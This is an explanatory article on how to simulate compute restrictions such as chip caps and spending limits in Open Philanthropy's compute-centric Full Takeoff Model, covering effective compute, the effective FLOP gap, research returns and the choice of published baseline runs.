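# Simulating compute restrictions in Open Philanthropy's compute-centric model of AI takeoff

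## The model and the two numbers a restriction changes

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) simulates AI training, research into chips and algorithms, and the world economy around them. Tom Davidson developed it at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, to estimate how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of the world's cognitive work to automating all of it. Computing power ("compute") enters the model at almost every step, so someone can also use the FTM to lower spending on compute, slow the improvement of hardware or cap the supply of chips, and see how far the dates of these automation milestones move.

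The report behind the model, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, came out on 27 June 2023, some months after a first draft. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, wrote the code, ran the simulations and put the model online at takeoffspeeds.com. The site centres on a playground, where users can change the model's inputs and get new graphs and tables. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* also lists four ready-made analyses on the site. Two summarise large batches of runs with randomly drawn inputs (10,000 draws in the main one), one varies the inputs to see which matter most, and one compares several scenarios.

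The FTM builds on an earlier forecast, Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report. Cotra used comparisons with brains and other biological systems, together with trends in machine learning, to guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She then estimated when better algorithms and bigger training runs would together meet that requirement. Bio Anchors assumes that both algorithms and hardware improve at a steady exponential rate. In a forum post on the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson names two major changes. In the FTM, progress in hardware and algorithms depends on research spending, and AI that can do only part of the work already speeds up the research. For the second change he drew on economists' models of automation; Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the one by Aghion,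 Jones and Jones as an example.

Both changes matter for simulating a restriction. In Bio Anchors, a cut in compute spending only lowers the projection of available compute. In the FTM, the same cut can also delay the AI systems that would have helped with the next round of research, so its effects compound.

### Effective compute and the central assumption

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Large numbers are written in the form 1e30, which means a one followed by thirty zeros, and a factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a training run of 1e30 physical FLOP in 2025 would count as 1e31 effective FLOP.

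This way of counting rests on the framework's central assumption, which is that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. AGI here means AI, whether one system or many working together, that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The effective compute needed to train it is called the AGI training requirement. "With 2020 algorithms" is meant fairly generously, since Davidson imagines that experts in 2020 receive the compute and then have two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run.

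His best guess for the requirement is 1e36 FLOP. He explains in the full text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, that he took Cotra's median of 1e35 for transformative AI and added one OOM because AGI is harder to achieve. The largest training run he knew of in July 2022 had used about 3e24 FLOP, which left a gap of between eleven and twelve OOMs (a hand calculation). Better algorithms can close part of that gap. If algorithms became a thousand times more efficient than in 2020, 1e33 physical FLOP would be enough.

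In the FTM, compute and algorithms are interchangeable in a training run, so a thousandfold improvement in algorithms exactly offsets a thousandfold shortage of chips. A restriction therefore mostly postpones AGI. It could prevent AGI only if algorithms stopped improving before they had made up the shortfall, which is possible because the FTM caps software progress.

Davidson acknowledges ways the assumption could fail. His framework has AGI come from improving and scaling up the current approach to machine learning, with no new paradigm, whereas Bio Anchors gave some probability to no amount of compute being enough in 2020. The FTM also has no separate input for training data or for the simulated environments in which AI systems practise, and it assumes that capabilities improve continuously. In the long summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson tentatively puts about 6% on a big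 jump around the human range, meaning more than ten years of ordinary progress at once. If AGI depended on an insight that somebody could find with modest hardware, a limit on chips would delay it by less than the FTM suggests.

### The effective FLOP gap

AGI is the far end of the scale. To say anything about the road there, Davidson needs a second point, and he takes AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. The effective FLOP gap is the number of times more effective compute it takes to train AI for 100% of the tasks than for 20%. With his best-guess inputs the arithmetic is short:

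- 1e32 effective FLOP is enough to train AI for 20% of cognitive tasks.
- 1e36 effective FLOP is enough to train AI for 100% of them.
- The gap is 1e36 / 1e32 = 10,000, or four OOMs.

The model interpolates for percentages in between. The relevant quantity is the effective compute in the largest single training run. The world's total stock of chips matters here only because it affects how much compute that run can use.

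Four OOMs is a compromise between conflicting clues, and Davidson finds anything from about one to about eight plausible. OpenAI's GPT-3 took roughly 300 times more training compute than GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which makes about five OOMs. Comparing human brains gives a much smaller number. A brain 10% bigger goes with around five extra IQ points. If that relation held up to a brain ten times bigger, which Davidson admits is a heroic extrapolation, the gain would be some 120 points, and the matching increase in training compute would be about two OOMs. The gap could also exceed five OOMs if automating the last tasks means training AI on work that takes months, while the first fifth needs only practice on tasks of a few seconds. But it could be small, because it's awkward to automate part of a job when the rest depends on it, so AI that can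 usefully take over a fifth of the work may already be close to AI that can take over everything. None of this evidence is strong, and Davidson doesn't claim it is.

A compute restriction changes how fast the effective compute in the largest run grows, first up to 1e32 and then from 1e32 to 1e36. It does not change the size of the gap.

### What "could readily automate" means

The FTM dates its milestones by when AI *could readily automate* a given share of cognitive tasks, which requires three conditions. First, AI must be capable of doing the tasks. Second, there must be enough compute to run enough copies to replace everyone who does them. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion a day of the same quality. Third, firms must be able to switch profitably, with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation if they prioritise it.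 The model dates full automation to when all three conditions hold for 100% of cognitive tasks.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. Diagnosing a leak counts as a cognitive task for a plumber, but turning the wrench doesn't. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add something like $10 trillion a year. He calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. He argues that a few one-off successes such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and that by 50% the transformation may already have happened. He also concedes that nobody can straightforwardly measure these percentages, at least for now. Observers would therefore have to argue about when AI reached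 20% in the real world, even though a simulation gives an exact date.

Full automation differs from AGI in its requirement about copies, since AGI needs only a single running copy. With Davidson's best-guess inputs the difference hardly matters, because training takes so much more compute than running. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies by the time anyone trains AGI. Even if only one in a hundred of those could run, there would be 100 billion (a hand calculation). The difference would matter more if AGI were much easier to train, because the stock of chips would then be small when AGI arrived. It could also matter more under a restriction that limited the everyday running of AI but not the large training runs.

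Spare running compute can substitute for training compute. An AI that thinks for longer, or produces many answers and picks the best, can match one from a bigger training run. Davidson thinks this might reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more. The requirement for AGI without this help is 1e36, so full automation can come before any training run is that large.

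The conditions do not require AI to actually be deployed. Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. In the forum post he guesses that capabilities will take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, but that the economy will take around ten years to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%, provided that the AI is aligned (that it pursues the goals people intended). A law that kept capable AI out of hospitals would not, by definition, move the date of full automation. However, the simulation assumes that AI is used in chip and software research as soon as it is capable of the work, which is part of why the later dates come as early as they do.

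### Delay and final transition

Two numbers summarise what a restriction does in the model. The delay is the date of full automation in the restricted run minus the date in a run without the restriction. Every other input must be the same in both runs, or the difference will also reflect, say, a different guess about the AGI training requirement. The final transition is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and full automation. Davidson calls this period takeoff, but other writers have used that word for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which comes after full automation and isn't covered by either number.

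It's tempting to assume that a longer delay means a longer final transition. It need not. The final transition changes by the delay at the 100% mark minus the delay at the 20% mark, so everything depends on where along the road the lost years fall. The dates in this table are invented and come from no run of the model:

| Invented run | 20% mark | Full automation | Delay | Final transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
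| No restriction | 2050 | 2055 | none | 5 years |
| All the slowing before the 20% mark | 2060 | 2065 | 10 years | 5 years |
| All the slowing after the 20% mark | 2050 | 2065 | 10 years | 15 years |
| Slow start, faster finish | 2062 | 2065 | 10 years | 3 years |

All three restrictions delay full automation by ten years. In the second row, the delay comes before AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, and going from there to full automation takes as long as it would have without the restriction. In the third row, the ten years are added to the period when AI already has an enormous economic impact but falls short of full automation. In the last row, the delay is the same, but the final transition to full automation is more abrupt than it would have been with no restriction.

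Which of these is better depends on what the time is for. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons to care about the length of takeoff. One is that a longer takeoff leaves more time for clear evidence of danger to appear and for people to respond. Another is that safety research is probably most useful on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. A slow takeoff also gives progress more time to spread, which makes a single actor less likely to gain a decisive lead. Ten years before the 20% mark do little for any of these, although they may help with slower work such as training researchers or building institutions.

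Davidson did find the two numbers moving in opposite directions, in an experiment that didn't involve restrictions. He held the difficulty of AGI fixed and shortened the final transition by two years. Full automation then came three years later, so the 20% mark must have come five years later (a hand calculation). His explanation is that if the transition is shorter and AGI is as hard as before, the first AI able to speed up research is harder to build. It therefore arrives later, and the world spends longer making progress without its help.

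## How spending, chips and hardware progress work inside the model

The FTM moves forward in small timesteps, and the help that early AI systems give to research comes in through a calculation that repeats at every step. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy gives the order:

1. Multiply the efficiency of the algorithms by the number of operations a dollar buys (FLOP/$) and by the dollars that go into the largest training run. The product is the effective compute in that run.
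2. Look up what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform with that much effective compute, and check that there are enough chips to run it on those tasks.
3. Work out how much software research, hardware research and ordinary production people and AI get done together.
4. Use the results to update the algorithms, FLOP/$ and spending, then start again.

"Software" in this model means the algorithms for training AI, and progress in hardware means a rise in FLOP/$.

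The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* breaks the loop into three chains, which all start with better AI automating more tasks and lead back to better AI. More automation raises AI's economic impact, which attracts investment. It also speeds up hardware research, which makes compute cheaper, and it speeds up research on algorithms. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the final transition takes about 12 years without these effects and about 5 with them.

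### Dollars and chips in the largest run

The largest training run known in July 2022 was for Google's language model PaLM and cost an estimated $10 million. The AGI training requirement is about 330 billion times as large as that run. It could be met with algorithms and chips that are each a thousand times better and a budget 330,000 times bigger, or $3.3 trillion. If a restriction held the budget to $10 billion, algorithms and chips together would have to improve by another factor of 330. These hand calculations ignore software progress between 2020 and 2022.

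Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP/$ + growth of dollars on the largest run

This is exact only for instantaneous growth rates, which Davidson uses throughout. At an instantaneous rate of 40%, a quantity grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.49, over a year. Dividing an instantaneous rate by 230% converts it into orders of magnitude per year.

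Davidson then splits the dollars:

dollars on the largest run = world spending on compute × training share

The training share is the fraction of the world's AI compute that goes into the largest training run. The model's "dollars" are closer to a count of chips. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson interprets world spending on compute as the number of chips and FLOP/$ as the operations per chip, and he ignores how rising demand would raise the price of a given chip. As a result, a law that halves spending has much the same effect in the model as an export control that halves the number of chips. In reality, scarcity would make chips more expensive, while a spending limit would probably make them cheaper.

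Davidson guesses that once investors take AI seriously, world spending on compute will grow at about 22% a year, doubling roughly every three years. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, grew at 14% to 29% a year, depending on the period. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45% a year, but chips have a far more complicated supply chain. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories could double in that time, the annual growth rate would be 14% to 35%. Davidson would be surprised by growth below 10% or above 40%.

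The training share can rise much faster because raising it doesn't require new factories. Drew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated for Davidson that the world's discrete graphics processors could perform about 2e28 FLOP in a year of non-stop use. Davidson takes 10% of that total as a realistic maximum for one run, which could mean using 30% of the world's compute for four months. That would have allowed a run of 2e27 FLOP, about three OOMs above the largest of 2022. He expected this gap to shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030 because spending on the largest run would grow much faster than the number of chips.

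The published figures for how quickly the share rises don't quite agree. Davidson describes a tenfold increase every two years, or about threefold every year, which is an instantaneous rate of around 110%. But his totals use 75%, which is only a little more than a doubling each year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about three years (hand calculation).

With the lower rate, spending on the largest training run initially grows by 22% + 75% = 97% a year. Adding 31% for software and about 23% for FLOP/$ brings total growth to 151%, or roughly 0.7 OOMs a year. In Davidson's model, growth slows to about 0.4 OOMs a year once the training share reaches its maximum, not counting any speedup from automation.

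If a restriction froze the number of chips in the world but let newer chips replace old ones, growth of the largest run would drop from 151% to 129%, or about 15% slower, while the training share still had room to rise. After that, it would drop from 76% to 54%, or about 29% slower. These hand calculations cover only the direct effect and leave out the research that the lost compute would have supported. A chip freeze can therefore look weak at first, while developers can still gather existing chips into bigger runs. A limit on training runs alone would instead leave the room in the training share unused, so developers could use it once the limit lapsed.

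### Wake-up

The faster growth rates apply only after a point that Davidson calls "wake up", when investors and governments recognise AI's economic potential. He expects such a point because, when he wrote the report, investment in AI was only in the tens of billions of dollars a year, while he thought systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions to world output. He doesn't model why investors change their minds, and in his summary he calls the assumptions about investment "hacky".

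Several things change at wake-up:

- World spending on compute starts to grow at 22%, and the training share climbs towards its maximum.
- Human spending on hardware research, which had been growing at 4% or 5% a year, grows at 17%.
- Human spending on software research speeds up only from about 20% to 25%, because it was already growing fast.
- A much larger part of the world's compute goes to running AI systems that do research. For software research alone, the model's limit is about 10% of world compute according to the full report and about 20% according to the summary.

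In the FTM, wake-up comes when AI can readily automate a certain share of tasks. Open Philanthropy's summary gives this threshold as 6% in its main text but 3% in a footnote. The investment boom starts earlier with the 3% threshold, when AI is less capable, so it helps to check which value the playground uses before comparing a run with published results.

Wake-up happens when AI reaches a certain level of capability, so a restriction that comes early enough also delays wake-up. If AI reaches that level four years late, the surge in spending on chips and research also starts four years late. A restriction that starts after wake-up can't delay the surge, which has already begun. In the model, a restriction can't itself alert investors to AI's importance or scare them off. Someone who expects either reaction has to build it into the inputs.

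### From research budgets to better chips and algorithms

For both kinds of research the FTM uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Its central rule is that each time cumulative research spending doubles, the quality of the technology doubles r times:

new level / old level = (new cumulative spending / old cumulative spending)^r

Davidson estimates r at about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Doubling cumulative spending on hardware research would therefore raise FLOP/$ about 32-fold, while doubling it for software would make algorithms only about 2.4 times as efficient (hand calculations). The rule also implies that ideas get harder to find, because each doubling of FLOP/$ or algorithmic efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. That is about 15% more for hardware and 74% more for software.

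The hardware figure depends on which years of data are used. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson divides the growth of FLOP/$ by the growth of cumulative spending and gets 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 but 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. He settles on 5.2, which comes from data on graphics processors between 2006 and 2022.

The software figure is much less certain. OpenAI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020. Combining this with an estimate of research spending on computer vision gives r = 2.5. Davidson then halves r, following Cotra, because researchers improve faster on a benchmark they can test against than on something nobody has built. Leaving r at 2.5 would make AGI arrive about three years sooner in the model. In the randomised runs, he allows r to be anywhere from 0.8 to 5, a wide range for a number that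 determines how far algorithms can make up for missing chips.

What counts in this rule is cumulative spending, so a rise in annual budgets takes a long time to show. Suppose annual spending on hardware research has been growing at 5% for a long time. The total ever spent then equals 20 years of spending at the current level. If annual spending now starts growing at 17%, the first bigger budgets are still small beside that total:

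| Years after the change | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of FLOP/$ (r = 5) | Doubling time of FLOP/$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 8% | 42% | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 12% | 59% | 1.2 years |
| 15 | 14% | 72% | 1.0 years |
| Eventually | 17% | 85% | 0.8 years |

These are hand calculations without any automation. They fit Davidson's statement that cumulative spending grows faster than 10% only after about eight years.

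The same inertia makes limiting hardware research budgets a slow way to restrict compute in the FTM. If a government held the growth of these budgets at 5% instead of letting it rise to 17%, FLOP/$ would be lower by a factor of only about 1.5 after five years, but by a factor of about 5.5 after ten (hand calculations). The restriction would therefore achieve little if AGI is only a few years off.

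A sudden jump in spending would act faster than a change in the growth rate. If annual budgets doubled overnight, FLOP/$ would improve by about 63% in the next year instead of 28%, but it would still rise year by year rather than all at once. Davidson worries that leaving out such a jump at wake-up makes his forecast too slow, but he isn't sure the field could absorb so much money productively.

The FTM applies a penalty to research done in parallel, so ten researchers make more progress in ten years than a hundred make in one. Because of this penalty, halving a year's research budget removes less than half of that year's progress.

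### What partial automation adds

AI changes how much research a given budget buys. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions at the model's core, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. All three are constant elasticity of substitution (CES) functions. The elasticity measures how easily more work on one task can make up for too little on another. In the FTM, extra work can only partly make up for such a shortfall, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output.

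A stripped-down version with no machinery shows how this works. Suppose people begin by doing one unit of work on every task, and AI then automates a share x of the tasks. The people move to the remaining tasks, where they now do h = 1/(1−x) units on each. AI does a units on each task it has taken over. Output, compared with a starting value of 1, is

Y = [x·a^ρ + (1−x)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ sets the strength of the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

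If AI does as much on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, then a = h and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1−x). This is the minimum gain, since firms would have no reason to automate a task on which AI did less. The gain is largest when AI is unlimited. Because ρ is negative, a^ρ then shrinks to zero and the formula becomes Y = (1−x)^(1/ρ) × 1/(1−x), which equals 1/(1−x)^3 when ρ = −0.5.

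For x = 50%, the minimum is 1/0.5 = 2 and the maximum is 1/0.5^3 = 8. The doubling comes from having twice as many people on each task that people still do. The remaining factor of four comes from doing far more of the automated tasks. Getting near the maximum takes a lot of AI. If AI does ten times as much per task as people do, output is 4.6 times the original, and if it does a hundred times as much, output is still only 6.6 times the original (hand calculations).

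So in the FTM, the effect of a restriction depends a good deal on whether it limits the compute for running AI or for training it. Cutting the compute for running AI by a factor of ten, from a hundred times the human level to ten times, would reduce output in this example by about 30%. But if smaller training runs meant that AI could automate only 20% of the tasks, output could not exceed 1/0.8^3, or 1.95, however many chips were available to run it.

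The same formula applies to research, with research done per year in place of output. The gain from AI multiplies what people contribute, so if human effort doubles and AI doubles its effect, research input quadruples. Davidson cautions that the formula gives only the immediate boost. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain fades over time if the effective FLOP gap is wide.

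The full model adds tasks that only machinery can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra machinery would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The FTM also makes research somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can automate 20% of economic tasks, it may have automated, say, 40% of research tasks.

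In the early stages, growth in human spending still drives most of the progress. The full report estimates when AI's contribution overtakes it, using a simpler formula that leaves out the strong bottlenecks and assumes effective compute grows at 100% a year. For software, AI's contribution to the growth of research is the share of tasks automated times 100%, which passes the 25% growth of human spending when AI does a quarter of the tasks. Hardware research gives about the same answer. For spending on compute, AI has to do around 45% of tasks, since it affects that spending only by making the whole economy grow. If growth in world output rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster. Davidson thinks this understates the effect, because AI would probably work disproportionately on making more chips. Including the bottlenecks would raise all these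 thresholds.

A restriction that takes effect before AI does a quarter of research tasks therefore works mainly by changing what people buy and build. Later, it also removes a growing amount of research that AI would have done.

### Why fewer chips also slow the algorithms

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* gives rough figures for how fast each component grows during the final transition. More spending contributes about 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, cheaper compute 0.2 and better algorithms 0.8. If a restriction stopped spending growth and chip improvement but didn't affect algorithms, the largest run would still grow at 0.8 OOMs a year instead of 1.3 (a hand calculation). On these figures, limits on compute remove well under half of the speed.

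But in the FTM, restricting compute slows progress in algorithms too. Smaller training runs produce AI that can do fewer of the tasks in software research, and fewer chips can run fewer copies of that AI. Even if people did all the thinking, they would still need compute for experiments, because researchers have to test their ideas by training and running models. In the FTM, this compute plays the same role in software research as machinery does in the rest of the economy. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, a limited amount of it can hold back software progress.

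The size of the effect depends on what share of software research consists of experiments. With an invented share of 30% and the same bottleneck of ρ = −0.5, halving the compute for experiments while leaving everything else unchanged would reduce the year's research input by about 21%. Cutting it to a tenth would reduce the input by about 63%. These figures are hand calculations, not runs of the model. The loss is small at first because researchers still have their other inputs, but it grows as experiments become the scarce input.

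The FTM measures compute for experiments in physical FLOP, not effective compute, so better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers but don't increase this input. That may be too strict, since more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need. Some published results may also leave out the constraint. The summary and main text of the *Takeoff speeds report* describe it as part of the model, but according to a footnote in the full report, the simulation omits bottlenecks from experiments.

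The value of r affects whether software could keep accelerating with no new chips. Once AI does all the software research, better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same hardware, and those researchers improve the algorithms further. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress accelerates. Davidson thinks there is about a 65% chance that this happens temporarily after AGI. His best guess for r is 1.25, only slightly above that threshold.

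For hardware, he multiplies r by the share of the research that doesn't depend on machinery before comparing it with 1. By the same test, software progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if experiments made up less than 20% of the research, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. This is a hand calculation with the simpler formula, and the CES bottleneck would make the condition harder to meet. If experiments are a large part of AI research, limits on chips should therefore slow algorithmic progress considerably. If their share is tiny and r is high, better algorithms could make up much of the loss.

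### Old chips, new chips and ceilings

A better algorithm can run on every suitable existing chip as soon as it is found, but a better chip design helps only after a factory has made the chips. The FTM therefore tracks the total stock of AI chips separately from each year's production. It also has an optional lag between designing a chip and starting to manufacture it, since a new design may need new equipment or a new factory.

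As an invented example, suppose the world has 100 units of chips and makes 50 more each year, with no chips wearing out. If this year's new chips use a design that performs twice as many operations per chip, total compute at the end of the year is 100 + 2 × 50 = 200 instead of 150, a gain of a third. Faster growth in production also takes time to raise the total stock. Davidson finds that this lag makes takeoff slightly slower.

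A cap on new production therefore has little effect at first, because existing chips keep running. In converting Lohn's estimates, Davidson assumed that the world's stock was about twice a year's production. Halting all production at that ratio would leave two years' worth of production available for training and research until the chips wore out. It would also make hardware research useless while it lasted, since no factory could turn new designs into chips. A cap on the stock would limit compute sooner, but somebody would have to locate the existing chips and take some out of use.

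The FTM also caps spending when no restriction is applied. World spending on compute can rise to at most 10% of world output. Davidson starts from the roughly 60% of output that goes to wages, then lowers it because running AI has other costs and because AI may be cheaper than the people it replaces. The training share is at most 10%, so the largest training run can cost no more than 1% of world output. In most simulations, AGI arrives before spending gets that high.

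The sources also differ on the ceiling for hardware research spending, which is 3% of world output in the full report and 1% in the summary. Human spending that starts at $70 billion and grows 17% a year would take about 20 years to reach 3% of an $85 trillion world economy and about 15 years to reach 1% (a hand calculation that ignores economic growth). The choice of ceiling therefore makes little difference if AGI comes within ten years of wake-up.

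FLOP/$ and software have their own ceilings, which represent physical limits. As either approaches its ceiling, the model lowers r towards zero, so further research achieves less and less. In a fast scenario, none of the model's ceilings may matter much. A severe restriction could delay AGI long enough for research budgets and the training share to reach their ceilings first. After that, research budgets could grow only as fast as the world economy, and the largest training run could get more chips only if the world's stock grew.

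## Choosing the unrestricted baseline

A delay depends as much on the run without the restriction as on the run with it. Suppose a government plans to cap the supply of AI chips from 2035. If full automation would have come in 2033 without the cap, the cap comes too late to delay it, but if it would have come in 2044, the cap has nine years to slow progress towards it. Both dates are close to published results of the FTM.

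The delay a restriction causes also depends on how fast effective compute grows in the unrestricted baseline. If a restriction permanently cuts the largest training run's effective compute to a tenth of its baseline level, the delay is roughly the time effective compute takes to grow tenfold. That is 2.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year, Davidson's figure for human investment alone once the training share has reached its maximum. At the 1.3 OOMs a year in his slide deck, it is about nine months. These hand calculations leave out the research that the missing compute would have supported.

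### The published runs

Open Philanthropy's summary gives dates for three single runs, each with fixed inputs, and medians from the two Monte Carlo analyses, which are large batches of runs with random inputs. One batch uses Davidson's own distribution for the AGI training requirement, and the other uses a much lower one. The *Monte Carlo analysis* results page on the playground's website gives the same medians for the main batch, but the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same website, gives different ones.

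| Baseline | AGI training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | Full automation | Final transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, easier AGI | 1e33 | 3 OOMs | 2038 | no figure |
| Single run, best guess | 1e36 | 4 OOMs | 2044 | about 5 years |
| Single run, harder AGI | 1e39 | 6 OOMs | 2050 (doubtful) | no figure |
| Monte Carlo, main batch | median 1e36 | median 3.3 OOMs | median 2043.3 | median 2.9 years |
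| Monte Carlo, lower requirement | median 1e31 | no figure | median 2033.7 | median 1.7 years |
| Monte Carlo, description page | no figure | no figure | median 2045 | median 3.6 years |

The FTM's date of 2050 for the hardest case is doubtful because the original table contains an error. The table compares the FTM's dates with those of Bio Anchors and lists the difference. For the hardest case, Bio Anchors gives 2062, which is twelve years later than the FTM's date, but the table lists a difference of eight. The differences in the other two rows are correct. If the FTM's date is the wrong number, it should be 2054. Anyone who wants a late baseline should rerun this case instead of copying the date from the table.

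The single runs differ in both the requirement and the gap. A higher requirement makes full automation later, while a wider gap makes it earlier, so the thousandfold increase in the requirement would by itself cause a delay longer than the six years between the first two runs. Davidson ranks the requirement first and the gap second among the inputs that matter most for the length of the final transition, so these two are the most important to state with any result.

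The 2044 run also appears to leave out the effect of letting AI think for longer in place of a bigger training run, because the summary introduces that effect only after the table. According to Open Philanthropy, the effect brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. If so, a best-guess run that includes it would reach full automation in about 2039 (a hand calculation). A user who leaves the effect on in one run and off in the other would get a delay of about five years with no restriction.

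### How the Monte Carlo works

For the main batch, Epoch's researchers drew new inputs for each of the 10,000 runs. Davidson had given each input a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, with the aggressive value making the final transition faster. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

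For example, the returns to software research, r, have a range of 0.8 to 5 and a best guess of 1.25. Half of the draws are above 1.25, and about a quarter are above 2.5, because 2.5 is midway between 1.25 and 5 on a logarithmic scale. This is a hand calculation, before the corrections below. No draw can fall outside the range, even if the range is wrong.

Draws for the AGI training requirement instead come from Cotra's distribution in Bio Anchors. Davidson moved the distribution up by one OOM, as he had done with her median. He also lowered the probability, from 10% to 4%, that AGI would take more compute than evolution used to produce human brains.

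The draws for different inputs are correlated. If spending grows quickly in one area of AI, such as software research, it usually grows quickly in the others too, and Open Philanthropy describes this correlation as strong in its summary. A high requirement has a medium correlation with a wide gap, and a low requirement has a medium correlation with fast growth in investment, since investment then starts from a lower base. Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results, although the fixed ranges have the opposite effect.

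Some combinations of inputs are inconsistent with what AI could do in 2022. If AGI needed 1e30 FLOP and the gap were eight OOMs, then 1e22 FLOP would have been enough for a fifth of all cognitive work, and the largest run of the time was 300 times bigger than that (a hand calculation). Epoch's code therefore rejects any draw which implies that AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. It then redraws every input except the compute requirement for AGI until the draw passes. It keeps the requirement because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the fact that transformative AI did not seem close, and adjusting it again would count the same evidence twice.

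This rule rejects many draws with wide gaps, so the median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3. That alone shortens the typical final transition from about five years to about four. The possibility that research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortens it further, to about three. The rule also depends on the model's start date. Davidson estimates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about half a trillion dollars a year to world output. Someone who restarts the model from 2026 would have to decide whether AI has since passed 1%. If it has, the old threshold would reject the draws that match the real world.

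### Medians and single runs

The runs vary widely around the medians. In the main batch, a tenth of the runs reach full automation by the middle of 2029, but 11% don't reach it before 2100. Among the runs that finish by 2100, the final transition takes 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 at the 90th. With the lower requirement, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2027 and late 2054 for the date of full automation, and 0.5 and 6.1 years for the final transition. Some of the earliest dates have already passed without full automation, so a careful user would drop those runs before quoting a median.

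A median is also a poor baseline to subtract from. On the *Monte Carlo analysis* page, the median date is 2038.3 for AI that can readily automate 20% of tasks and 2043.3 for 100%. These dates are 5.0 years apart, but the median final transition is 2.9 years. Both figures can be right, because the median run for one quantity needn't be the median run for another, and the transition figure leaves out the unfinished runs. So there may be no single run with full automation in 2043.3 and a final transition of 2.9 years. To use the Monte Carlo as a baseline, someone would have to apply the restriction to each of the 10,000 draws, subtract run by run, and only then summarise the delays.

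Davidson also published his own probabilities for the final transition, which he got by adjusting the Monte Carlo results by eye. His median is 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. He puts more weight than the simulation does on a sudden jump in capabilities, and otherwise expects the transition to take about 30% longer because of delays left out of the model. He allows for ordinary testing before deployment but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as holding AI back for more than six months. In that sense his probabilities describe an unrestricted world. But they can't be used to calculate a delay, because no simulation run produces them and so they can't be recomputed with fewer chips.

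### Which version of the model

The medians on the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* page, 2045 and 3.6 years, probably come from a different version of the model or its inputs, though the page doesn't explain the difference. The two median dates are 1.7 years apart, so comparing a restricted run from one version with an unrestricted run from the other could show a delay of that size that the restriction didn't cause.

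There are smaller mismatches too. Open Philanthropy's summary gives the 90th percentile of the final transition as about 11 years in its text and 12.5 in its table. It also gives the AGI training requirement in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, whereas the playground's website uses 2022 algorithms. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms is equivalent to about 1.7e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms (a hand calculation). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the requirement, but it is another reason to take both runs from the same source.

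Epoch AI described the model as still under active development when it launched the playground, and it linked to a public code repository. A user who wants others to be able to check a result should save all the inputs for both runs, the date and, if possible, the code version. A link to the playground isn't enough, because its defaults may change.

### A much earlier baseline

Some people consider the requirement of 1e36 FLOP high. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who gave Davidson feedback on the report, published alternative inputs with a requirement of 3e29 FLOP. His optional changes raise r for software from 1.25 to 2.5, which he considers closer to the empirical evidence, and narrow the effective FLOP gap from four OOMs to two.

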